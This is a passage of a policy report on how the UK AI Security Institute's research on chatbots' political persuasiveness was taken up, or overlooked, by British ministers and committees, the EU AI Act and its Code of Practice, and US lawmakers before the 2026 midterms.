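The Trends Report follows the Levers study more closely than the International AI Safety Report does. Both reports discuss model scale first, but AISI adds that post-training raises persuasiveness more than size does, and that future gains will probably come from better post-training. AISI also warns that small open models trained to persuade make the capability available to more people, and it reports the loss of accuracy, which the International AI Safety Report omits.

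AISI goes too far, however, when it writes that persuasiveness increases with scale both in the open models it trained and in the companies' models. The Levers study found no reliable increase among the companies' models, but an official would reasonably take AISI's sentence to mean that each larger release from a company like OpenAI will be more persuasive than the last.

The chapter is also inconsistent about accuracy. In the main text, AISI lists model scale among the factors that make chatbots more persuasive and less accurate. Under the graph, it writes that its open models became more accurate as they grew and that the accuracy of the companies' models varied widely. There is much stronger evidence that instructing chatbots to supply facts makes them less accurate.

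AISI gives the size of the persuasion effect only in a graph. It leaves out how much of the effect remained after a month and that personalisation had a small effect.

AISI writes that models are becoming more persuasive, but that its early research suggests this has "not yet manifested in increased real-world belief in misinformation", and it calls for vigilance. This sentence, the most useful one to a minister, combines two studies. The finding on persuasiveness comes from the Levers study, and the finding on belief comes from Luettgau and colleagues' trials of chatbots against search engines. Those trials were experiments on assigned topics, and AISI had not measured whether belief in misinformation was rising among the public, so "not yet" implies monitoring that nobody was doing. Later in the chapter, AISI acknowledges that the question is still open and that other studies found otherwise.

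AISI changed its description of the 13% figure again in the Trends Report, to voters who researched "election-related topics in the week before" the 2024 general election. This too is narrower than what the survey asked.

AISI makes no proposals about law or regulation in the Trends Report, leaving ministers and Parliament to decide what action to take, if any.

### From a press release to a minister's answer

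Members of Parliament (MPs) can put written questions to a government department, and the minister's answer goes on the public record. Through one such exchange, readers can trace the Levers study from publication to a government response.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) announced the *Science* paper on 4 December 2025 in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. A week later, the University of Oxford's main website carried a similar notice, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Both notices described the research as a joint study by the Oxford Internet Institute and AISI.

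On 15 December, the MP John Slinger asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology what assessment it had made of the impact of AI chatbots on political campaigns, "particularly regarding regulation", according to *Elections* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. He referred to the press release of 11 December and named the University of Oxford as its publisher. He did not mention AISI or otherwise indicate that the department itself had helped produce the research.

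Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in writing on 23 December that AI was developing quickly and unpredictably, that chatbots offered opportunities and risks, and that the government needed to understand their effects scientifically, especially on "the mental health of people in the UK". He said AISI was conducting a range of research projects and informed the government's ability to respond.

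Slinger had asked for an assessment of chatbots in political campaigns, but Narayan did not give one, and he did not mention elections or regulation. He replied that AISI was doing research, but did not say that the study Slinger had cited, one of the institute's largest experiments, was its own. His reference to mental health suggests that officials adapted an answer to another question about chatbots, although the record can't confirm this.

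Ministers often answer written questions in general terms, so a short reply doesn't prove that the department didn't know the findings. AISI published the Trends Report the same month, and the officials who drafted the answer may not have had the final text. But Narayan could have quoted the Levers preprint, which was five months old by then, or AISI's reassuring article on chatbots and voters, published in September.

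### The elections legislation

While Slinger waited for his answer, the government was preparing the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16. According to UK Parliament's *Modernising Elections* (2026), a committee inquiry page, the Bill had its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 2 March 2026. The government also plans automated voter registration and says the Bill will stop foreign actors from using money to interfere in elections. None of these measures covers what chatbots tell voters. The lower voting age was a manifesto commitment, so it predates all of AISI's persuasion studies.

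On 17 December 2025, an MP asked whether the government would use the Bill to regulate the online targeting of people with misinformation by foreign states or anyone else trying to influence a vote. Samantha Dixon, a minister in the housing and local government department, which handles elections, replied in January that protecting democracy from misinformation and foreign interference was an absolute priority, according to Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026). The Levers study's finding that tailoring arguments to individuals made little difference is relevant to the MP's question, but the Trends Report does not include it.

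The witnesses on the Bill had other concerns. At a hearing on 18 March, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, Harriet Andrews argued that young people need trustworthy places to find information as well as help dealing with disinformation. She worried that education alone would leave teenagers to cope with a very complicated information landscape. Written evidence from Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, cites reports by the World Economic Forum, the United Nations and parliamentary committees.

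On 27 March, Narayan answered two more questions, one on AI and election disinformation and the other on younger voters. He pointed to media literacy in both. In the answer on AI, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he also wrote that the Online Safety Act regulates AI-generated misinformation. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act, which places duties on online services. Narayan gave the example of the foreign interference offence, which requires companies to act against disinformation sponsored by other states.

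The protection is narrower than that answer suggests. The same day, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), its report on foreign information campaigns. According to the news site DIGIT's account of the findings, neither platforms nor Ofcom have to act on misinformation unless it overlaps with illegal content. The kind of persuasion that AISI tested would usually be legal. For example, a British campaign group could run a chatbot that won voters over with a stream of doubtful facts, without involving a foreign state and perhaps without breaking any law.

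### The inquiry that received the Levers study

The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the department in charge of elections, opened an inquiry called Modernising Elections alongside the Bill. It asked for evidence on voter turnout, registration, foreign donations and misinformation. A student society brought the Levers study to the inquiry.

In April 2026, the Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, a students' union group at the University of Nottingham, submitted evidence citing the Levers study and a *Nature* study of voter persuasion. The group acknowledged research that found only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 general election, but argued that this research was about deepfakes and other identifiable content. It said persuasive conversations are harder to counter because nobody can fact-check and label them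 in advance.

The students mainly used the Levers study to argue about rules that decide which AI models need the most scrutiny by the amount of computing power used to train them. They pointed out that a small open model had become about as persuasive as far larger ones, and soundly inferred that a threshold of this kind would miss it.

They were less careful with the numbers. They credited the 51% gain to "user-led fine-tuning", which had added almost nothing on its own. They also wrote that scale stops being a statistically significant predictor once a model can complete a task coherently, but in the Levers study persuasiveness rose with scale across all the models taken together. Their claim probably comes from Hackenburg's earlier research on single messages, which they also list.

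The students asked the committee to recommend:

- a standing unit, run by AISI and the Electoral Commission, to publish threat assessments every quarter and report to Parliament before each scheduled election;
- compulsory labels on political advertising generated by AI;
- tests of how persuasive AI systems are before their release for use in elections, with a parliamentary review of the rules if a system passes a set threshold.

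The proposed pre-release tests come closest to turning AISI's research into regulation, because they would use a measure of persuasion as a legal trigger. But the proposal came from a student society, and Parliament publishing it as evidence doesn't mean that any MP agrees with it.

The committee held three public hearings between April and June. Its 19 May session covered misinformation, algorithms, deepfakes and AI-generated content, according to the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Modernising Elections* (2026). The witnesses included a BBC journalist and people from Demos, Full Fact and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The witness lists for the three hearings include nobody from AISI and no Levers study author. This is surprising because the inquiry asked how to protect voters from misinformation, and a government institute had run the largest experiment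 on chatbots and political opinion.

The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party finance, sent its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, and two colleagues to the April hearing. Its documented interest in AI has concerned actual campaign material. The students cite the 2026 Gorton and Denton by-election, in which a registered party paid for content from an AI-generated influencer, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The Commission said only that it would consider the information in line with its remit.

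### Two committees call for an AI bill

Committees studying AI as a whole have gone further than those studying elections. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, questioned Narayan on 25 February 2026. The transcript is in its *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could block an AI system before its release. Narayan named the rules on automated decision-making and said most other regulation checks companies' compliance after release. When she compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, he replied that AI was more like the internet. He added that the UK had built a public body, AISI, that could examine models before release and help companies reduce the risks.

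She then asked whether he saw a gap in the law. He said that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act because it covers services where users interact with one another or search the live internet. He added that the government was seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring those chatbots under the Act. Of the measures in the parliamentary record, this one is the most likely to affect the systems that AISI studied. Narayan's stated reasons were online safety, self-harm and the testimony of bereaved families, so the measure can't be attributed to the persuasion studies. The powers would also do little about political persuasion if the Act's duties on misinformation still applied only to illegal content.

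The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026. In the accompanying notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it called for an AI bill, a single independent regulator and a ban on some uses of AI. It noted that companies deal with AISI voluntarily and that AISI has no statutory power. By contrast, the Dutch data protection authority, which has tested chatbots' voting advice, is a regulator.

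The uses that the committee suggested banning include "subliminal techniques", meaning influence that people are not aware of. This proposal is only weakly connected to research on persuasion, because the most persuasive chatbots in the Levers study used explicit claims that people could read and dispute. The European Union's AI Act, which is older than the study, already has a similar ban. Mondaq's legal summary, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), lists the report's three main areas of risk as discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy.

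A government spokesperson responded that the UK has the best-resourced AI security institute in the world, according to *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights* on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Narayan had answered Slinger similarly nine months earlier. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Late that month, the campaign group Privacy International wrote that the deadline had passed "with no commitments" in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, an account of its work on the inquiry. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, complained that ministers lacked urgency and that waiting to see what happens means noticing the risks too late, according to *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

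In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which also calls for legislation. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, lists ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, none of which is persuasion. The ten include the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

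### Degrees of uptake

The table applies the four degrees of uptake to the main British documents.

| Date | Document | What it took from the persuasion studies | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AISI's Trends Report | Results on scale, post-training and accuracy; the 32% and 13% figures | Figure reused |
| 15 December 2025 | Slinger's written question | Oxford's press release on the Levers study | Cited |
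| 23 December 2025 | Narayan's answer to Slinger | No finding; a general reference to AISI's research | None |
| January and March 2026 | Ministers' answers on election misinformation | No finding | None found |
| April 2026 | Students' evidence to the elections inquiry | The 51% and 27% figures, and the result for small models | Basis of the students' own recommendations, which are not official |
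| September 2026 | Human rights committee's notice of its report | No finding | None |
| November 2026 | Summary of the business committee's report | No finding | None found |

In the material searched, no official recommendation or bill provision is based on the persuasion studies. The search covered five written answers by ministers, evidence on the Representation of the People Bill, the elections inquiry's witness lists and one submission to it, Narayan's evidence to the human rights committee, and notices and summaries of committee reports. The notices don't reproduce footnotes, so the full reports may still cite the studies. Research briefings that Parliament's staff write for MPs, or internal papers at Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, may also cite them.

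Only AISI officially reused the figures, in a Trends Report summarising its own work. The report is therefore weak evidence that the findings influenced anyone else in government.

### Does an in-house institute reach ministers faster?

AISI's research probably reaches ministers and regulators more easily than university research does. AISI is part of the department whose ministers answer questions about AI, and Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom. A university team usually has to wait for a journalist, an MP or a committee to notice its paper.

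The strongest evidence that AISI's work can reach policy quickly concerns a risk other than persuasion. In late November 2026, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI systems could improve themselves faster than people can control them. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, Burnham received the letter over a weekend and soon read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. He also asked AISI to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

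Few academics could get a prime minister to quote their letter within days, but it is hard to tell how much effect this one had. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and the government was dealing with a cyberattack on its welfare department in which he said attackers had used AI tools. He would probably have had to say something about AI even without AISI's advice.

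Ministers also use AISI's published wording when it suits the question. In March 2026, Narayan answered a question on how the government defines loss of control over AI. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), follows the Trends Report almost phrase by phrase, including the remark that many experts take the possibility seriously. Officials in his department evidently had the report by then, so they could easily have used its passage on persuasion in the answers on elections later that month.

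On persuasion, the public record shows a slower and less direct route, in which a study that AISI co-wrote reached AISI's own department through a university press office and an MP. The MP questioned the minister only after the study had appeared in *Science* and Oxford had issued two press notices. Officials may have had private briefings long before, but the minister's answer shows no sign of them.

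### Evidence without legislation

The opposite view is that ministers praise AISI's research but Parliament can't turn it into rules. The two committees that called for an AI bill each support part of this view. The human rights committee pointed out that AISI has no statutory power, and the business committee concluded that AISI's expertise needs to be backed by enforceable law and a separate regulator.

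Narayan's exchange with Chakrabarti suggests a further problem: ministers can use the institute as an argument against new law. Chakrabarti asked why there was no approval before release, and Narayan cited AISI's voluntary testing as part of his answer. The government responded to the September report in the same way. This doesn't show that ministers would have legislated without AISI, but they did offer its work where their critics wanted legal powers.

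The persuasion studies alone do not show that AISI's evidence has failed. Ministers gave AISI no role in proposing laws, and AISI had told them that it saw no sign of chatbots increasing belief in misinformation outside the laboratory. Its researchers had also been cautious about whether their results would hold there, and their later follow-up found that most of the effect had faded. A minister who read all of this could reasonably decide to wait. However, no minister has publicly given these reasons, so nobody outside government can tell whether the department weighed the evidence or overlooked it.

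Under the business committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and a regulator would enforce the limits. The committee lists the lack of definitions for unacceptable harms and risk thresholds among the ten weaknesses. If Parliament adopted the plan, ministers would have to state whether a chatbot's ability to change political opinions is one of those harms.

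## The European Union's rules on AI manipulation

The European Union (EU) already had rules on AI manipulation when the Levers study came out, whereas in Britain the persuasion studies have not led to a rule. The EU has two sets of rules, both based on the AI Act, its general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first bans certain manipulative practices outright. The second applies to developers of the most advanced models, who can comply by following a Code of Practice that lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks they must always assess.

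### The ban on manipulative practices

Article 5 of the Act bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system that relies on subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a research briefing for Members of the European Parliament (Bentzen, 2025), explains that the ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make informed decisions. The resulting decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

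The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, as long as the technique has that effect.

The ban forbids providers from doing these things but does not require them to run tests or file reports, so companies have to judge for themselves whether it covers a product. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that complying with data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can help a company argue that its product is not banned. A chatbot labelled as AI may still fall under the ban because, as the Commission wrote in its guidelines, some deceptive techniques can distort people's behaviour even when they know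 they are dealing with a machine. The Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the ban, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

It is hard to say whether the chatbots in the Levers study would break this rule. The researchers instructed them to change people's minds, and the most persuasive ones made many inaccurate claims, but the study measured opinions, whereas the ban concerns behaviour and decisions. AISI's later petition experiments are closer to what the ban covers because signing a petition is an act, but a signature for electoral reform is unlikely to count as a significant harm. Most political persuasion by chatbots would probably be lawful under Article 5.

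A campaign chatbot is more likely to fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which covers systems that companies may sell if they meet extra duties. The category includes AI used to influence elections, Bentzen writes, but not tools that only help with campaign logistics. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties. The delay became law on 27 July 2026 and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

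### What developers must do under the Code

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing power. The chairs of the drafting groups expected the chapter to cover between five and 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

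Developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone deliberately distort what people believe or do, either across large populations or among those who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The drafters were particularly concerned about multi-turn conversations, and about influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect.

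For each of these risks, a developer has to:

1. write scenarios of how the model could cause the harm, and gather outside information, for example from literature reviews, forecasts or expert interviews;
2. test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including fine-tuning and prompting it as skilfully as a likely misuser would;
3. estimate how probable and how severe the harm is;
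4. compare the model with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which it has not reached;
5. hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again;
6. give the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, a report on all of this by the time the model goes on the market.

Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test and, where applicable, a comparison of the model's scores with human performance. Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

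The drafters did not set a level at which a model becomes too manipulative. Companies choose their own tiers and must justify them to the AI Office, so a lot depends on the thresholds in their own risk frameworks. They must use tiers for the four listed risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

### The Code came before the Levers study

The Code's final version appeared on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experiments in the Levers preprint had only finished in May, and the preprint was online by 18 July. Even at the start of July it would have come too late to shape the text, because the drafters had been working for nine months and had gone through several rounds of comments.

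The drafters could have heard about the results privately. The title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio as chair of one of the working groups behind the chapter. He also led the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat AISI hosted. But the chapter contains no evidence that they did. In their statement, the chairs mention AISI only to praise how it recruits technical staff and to urge the Commission to copy its methods.

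The drafters cite no persuasion research. They base the list of risks on unnamed "international approaches" and on recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that mentions negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of disinformation. In the chapter's own recitals, they invoke the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with scientific data. The lack of persuasion studies is partly due to the format, since the chapter is a set of commitments and not a review. However, the drafters do name a report by the research organisation RAND as an example of guidance on protecting models from theft.

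Harmful manipulation entered the Code because experts judged it serious, after consulting more than 1,000 stakeholders. This was defensible because smaller university experiments on persuasive chatbots already existed, and developers can hardly be expected to measure a risk nobody has told them to look for. The drawback is that the drafters had to guess which features of a chatbot make it manipulative.

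### How the category fits the later evidence

The Levers study supports some of the drafters' guesses. It found that conversation persuades people more than static messages do, which supports the drafters' concern about exchanges of several turns. The emphasis on fine-tuning and prompting also fits the results, because a company that tested its model without telling it to supply facts would understate how persuasive it could be in a campaign. Developers must also update their report if further post-training materially changes a model, and post-training had one of the largest effects on persuasion in the study.

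The drafters gave personalised targeting more prominence than the evidence supports. It appears twice in their short definition, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made little difference. A company that spent most of its testing budget on personalisation would therefore be testing the wrong thing. Targeting could still do harm, since it can also mean choosing whom to contact, which the experiments did not test.

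The computing threshold is a bigger problem because, as the Nottingham students told Parliament, the small open model that the Levers team trained to persuade falls well below it. The chairs objected that the threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted to keep the rules to a few companies, so they suggested that the Commission also consider a model's capabilities. The persuasion results support the same change for the opposite reason, because a capability test could bring in small models that the threshold misses.

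The Code may also have a loophole, because a developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model. The developer can show this partly through lightweight benchmarks. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published, provided the developer knows it well and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI could in principle choose the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the Levers study, though a regulator who knew the study would have grounds to question that choice.

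The studies could also help provide the human baseline that developers are supposed to report where one applies. Hackenburg and colleagues produced this kind of baseline in 2026, when they tested AI against debaters and professional canvassers. The Code's drafters could not have had it, because the first of those experiments began three months after the Code was published.

### Later documents from EU institutions

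EU bodies published several documents on AI manipulation after the Levers preprint, and the search for citations turned up none of AISI's studies.

| Date | Document | AISI studies | Academic persuasion studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Commission guidelines on the ban, first version | Too early for the Levers study | None found |
| July 2025 | Code of Practice, safety chapter | None | None |
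| July 2025 | Commission guidelines on the ban, later version | None found | None found |
| October 2025 | Joint Research Centre studies on general-purpose AI | None found | None found |
| November 2025 | European Democracy Shield | None found | None found |
| December 2025 | Bentzen's briefing for Parliament | None | Not the *Nature* study of voter persuasion |

The search covered the full text of the Code's safety chapter and Bentzen's briefing, but only summaries and announcements for the other documents. Footnotes or reference lists in those documents may therefore cite persuasion research that the search missed.

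According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the Commission adopted its non-binding guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The Observatory's summary connects the ban to an older EU rule against subliminal advertising, which suggests that the Commission was extending familiar consumer law. The later text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July, 11 days after the Levers preprint was online, so the Commission had little time to use the preprint.

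The Commission had more time with the Democracy Shield, a set of measures to protect elections and public debate, which it announced on 12 November 2025. According to Bentzen, the plan includes guidance on using AI responsibly in elections, a centre to coordinate work against foreign manipulation, and support for tools that detect AI-generated images, audio and video. Such tools would not counter chatbots that persuade people through text, the kind of persuasion the Levers study examines.

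The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, seems the body most likely to use large experiments. On 14 October 2025 it released six external studies meant to help regulators classify general-purpose models and assess their risks, according to the European Commission (2025). In another report, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the Centre proposed counting how many people use a model. This measure would suit persuasion better than computing power, because a small shift in each user's opinion matters more when a model has millions of users. The announcement justifies the measure by models' large-scale influence on society, but does not link this to persuasion.

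Bentzen's briefing is the clearest case of a missed source. It covers information manipulation and generative AI in 12 pages, and it appeared in the same month as large experiments on chatbots and political opinion in *Science* and *Nature*. Bentzen mentions an American executive order of 11 December, so she was still editing after that date. By then the Levers study had been in *Science* for a week, and its preprint had been public for nearly five months. She writes that AI-assisted influence campaigns are more persuasive than earlier ones, but links to neither the *Science* nor the *Nature* study.

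She does use other research, on how chatbots affect memory, critical thinking and the variety of people's writing, and on political bias and invented facts. On elections, she relies on surveys and on the Dutch data protection authority's tests of chatbot voting advice. She credits one finding on memory to Cornell University, which hosts the preprint server she links to, but the study came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Errors like this are one reason that searching a document for an institution's name can miss a study it uses.

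The briefing's emphasis on deepfakes, Russian campaigns and biased training data reflects what had already happened in European elections. An experiment with paid British volunteers may have seemed less urgent. A Member of Parliament who relied on the briefing would not have learned that researchers had measured how far chatbots shift political opinions.

### The AI Office's own tests

Persuasion research is more likely to influence how the AI Office checks compliance than the text of the law. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the Office invited bids for outside help worth €9.08 million, divided into six contracts. The contract for harmful manipulation is worth €1.2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared with €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for weapons and loss of control.

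The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors to run workshops with the AI Office, produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and build new evaluation tools. The winner of the manipulation contract will therefore help decide how much persuasive ability is too much, which the Code left open. The Levers study is clearly useful for this because it offers a tested way to measure persuasive effects and results for 19 models to compare new ones against. The contractor would also need the follow-up results on how quickly the effects fade, or it might base a threshold on changes in opinion that mostly disappear.

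SecureBio (2026) announced on 3 February that it was part of the consortium that had won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, has the contract on wider social risks. The search found no announcement of a winner for the harmful manipulation contract, and no public document connecting that contract to AISI's work.

Such a connection could exist without being publicly visible. The new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission, and developers have to publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could be testing models with a version of AISI's experiment, and this would not show up in a citation search.

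## Election integrity debates outside the United Kingdom

American lawmakers wrote to AI companies before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, mainly about forged videos and chatbots that give voters wrong information. Their best-known letters cite no study of persuasion, by AISI or anyone else, although *Science* had published the Levers study and *Nature* a university study of voter persuasion in December 2025.

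### Letters from Congress

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to 17 companies on 16 March 2026, including AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, platforms such as TikTok and Reddit, and editing-software makers such as Adobe. Warner (2026) based his case on two incidents before the 2024 elections. Russian-linked actors had used manipulated media to denigrate a vice-presidential candidate, and someone in the United States had cloned President Biden's voice for automated calls that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. In his footnotes, he cites a statement by federal security agencies, an NBC News report and one of his own press releases.

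Warner conceded that these attempts had "largely failed" to affect the elections, but argued that the technology had improved greatly since. The accompanying press release, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), adds a newer example, AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate that the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released a week earlier.

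In response to these incidents, he asked developers to attach watermarks and records of origin to the media their products generate, and to share their methods for detecting fakes. He asked platforms to screen uploads for the same marks. These measures suit forged videos, which do harm when people believe they are real. They would do little about a chatbot that changes people's minds by arguing with them, the kind of persuasion AISI tested.

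Much of the letter did not apply to Anthropic, which makes no models that generate images, video or audio (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). A senator who had used the persuasion research could have asked Anthropic to measure how much its chatbot changes voters' opinions and to publish the result.

In a letter of 13 May to seven companies, Michael Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, two members of the House of Representatives, wrote that when one AI system answers political questions for tens of millions of people, "a small bias in either direction can shape voter perception" (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026). This is a claim about persuasion, but the letter cites no experiments on chatbots and political opinions, which would have been the natural source for it.

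Their evidence on accuracy comes from the Institute for Advanced Study, an American research centre, which found that leading chatbots often gave inaccurate or incomplete answers to basic questions about voting in 2024. They also cite a ranking of the websites that AI models draw on most. They asked companies how they check their sources for partisan balance, whether anyone had audited the models' answers about candidates, and whether the companies would promise not to demote official campaign websites. Campaign websites exist to persuade, so research on how much chatbots change people's opinions would have complicated the last request.

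On 7 July, Lawler and Gottheimer wrote to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Election Commission and the federal cybersecurity agency. In this letter, also published by the Office of Representative Lawler (2026), they cited the same research, adding its findings that more than a third of answers were harmful or incomplete and 13% were biased. They reported that the companies had acknowledged the limits of voluntary safeguards, and asked the agencies to coordinate their monitoring.

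Chatbot errors about voting, such as a wrong registration deadline, are a different problem from political persuasion, which can rely entirely on true claims. AISI's research connects the two, because chatbots made less accurate claims as they became more persuasive. But researchers had instructed those chatbots to persuade, whereas Lawler and Gottheimer were asking about the ordinary products that voters use.

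### The Forum on Information and Democracy

AISI's research had more influence on a document written for several governments. The Forum on Information and Democracy supports the Partnership for Information and Democracy, a group of states that works on access to reliable information. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) is the background report for a project that Luxembourg, Ukraine and Spain co-chair. It is meant as the basis for those governments' discussions and doesn't represent their official positions.

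Şimşek cites the Levers study twice, for the claim that chatbots produce language that persuades "even when it is false" and for the claim that post-training and prompting raise persuasiveness while accuracy falls. This second summary is more faithful to the study than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which he also cites.

He is less careful with other results. He warns of "precision influence at population scale" through profiling and targeted messages, without mentioning that personalisation made little difference in the study he cites. Like some other writers, he also ties AISI's 13% figure too closely to voting, describing the information people sought as "directly relevant to electoral choice". He took the figure from AISI's article on chatbots and voters but does not mention that the article was reassuring.

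Şimşek uses persuasion research to describe the problem, but not to justify his proposals on elections. He suggests stricter duties at sensitive times such as elections, covering transparency, the origin of content, rapid response, and the amplification of synthetic material. For these he cites EU rules on platforms and political advertising and a 2024 statement by EU governments. He also suggests regulating how developers design chatbots. The results on post-training would support this well, but he bases his argument on EU platform law and a draft law in Ecuador.

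### The midterms and afterwards

In the last weeks before the vote, researchers and journalists concentrated on errors and fakes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. The test found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote, and a clear factual error in 5.1% of all answers. Forum AI, a start-up, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The two groups must have asked different questions or counted errors differently, so neither number is a safe basis for policy unless its method is known.

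The reported foreign operations also looked different from AISI's experiments. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. The operatives were trying to get newspapers to print their text rather than to draw voters into conversation.

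A news search for official reviews of AI's role in the midterms returned only coverage from before the vote. This does not show that no review exists, and agencies often take months to publish one. Fewer agencies may now be able to do so. Myers reported in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that the Trump administration dismantled the government teams that had worked against attempts to disrupt voting. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*.

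| Date | Document | Evidence it rests on | Use of persuasion studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Warner's letter to 17 companies | Deepfake incidents | None |
| May 2026 | Letter to seven companies from the Office of Representative Lawler | Academic research on accuracy | None |
| June 2026 | Şimşek's background report | AISI's studies, other academic work and deepfake incidents | Figure reused, though the document is advisory |
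| July 2026 | Letter to federal agencies from the Office of Representative Lawler | Academic research on accuracy | None |

The search did not cover lawmakers or election officials in Canada, Australia or Brazil, so it is unknown whether they have used the research. Canada and Australia held their federal elections in April and May 2025, before the Levers preprint appeared, so it could only have informed what officials there wrote afterwards.

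### Laboratory effects and real elections

Whether lawmakers overlooked something important depends on whether opinion changes in an experiment predict anything about an election. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, and Sacha Altay doubt that they do. In their main paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the worst predictions about AI in recent elections did not come true, and that long-established findings on how people use media and whom they trust explain why. In their summary, *Generative AI and elections*, published by the Reuters Institute, they write that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

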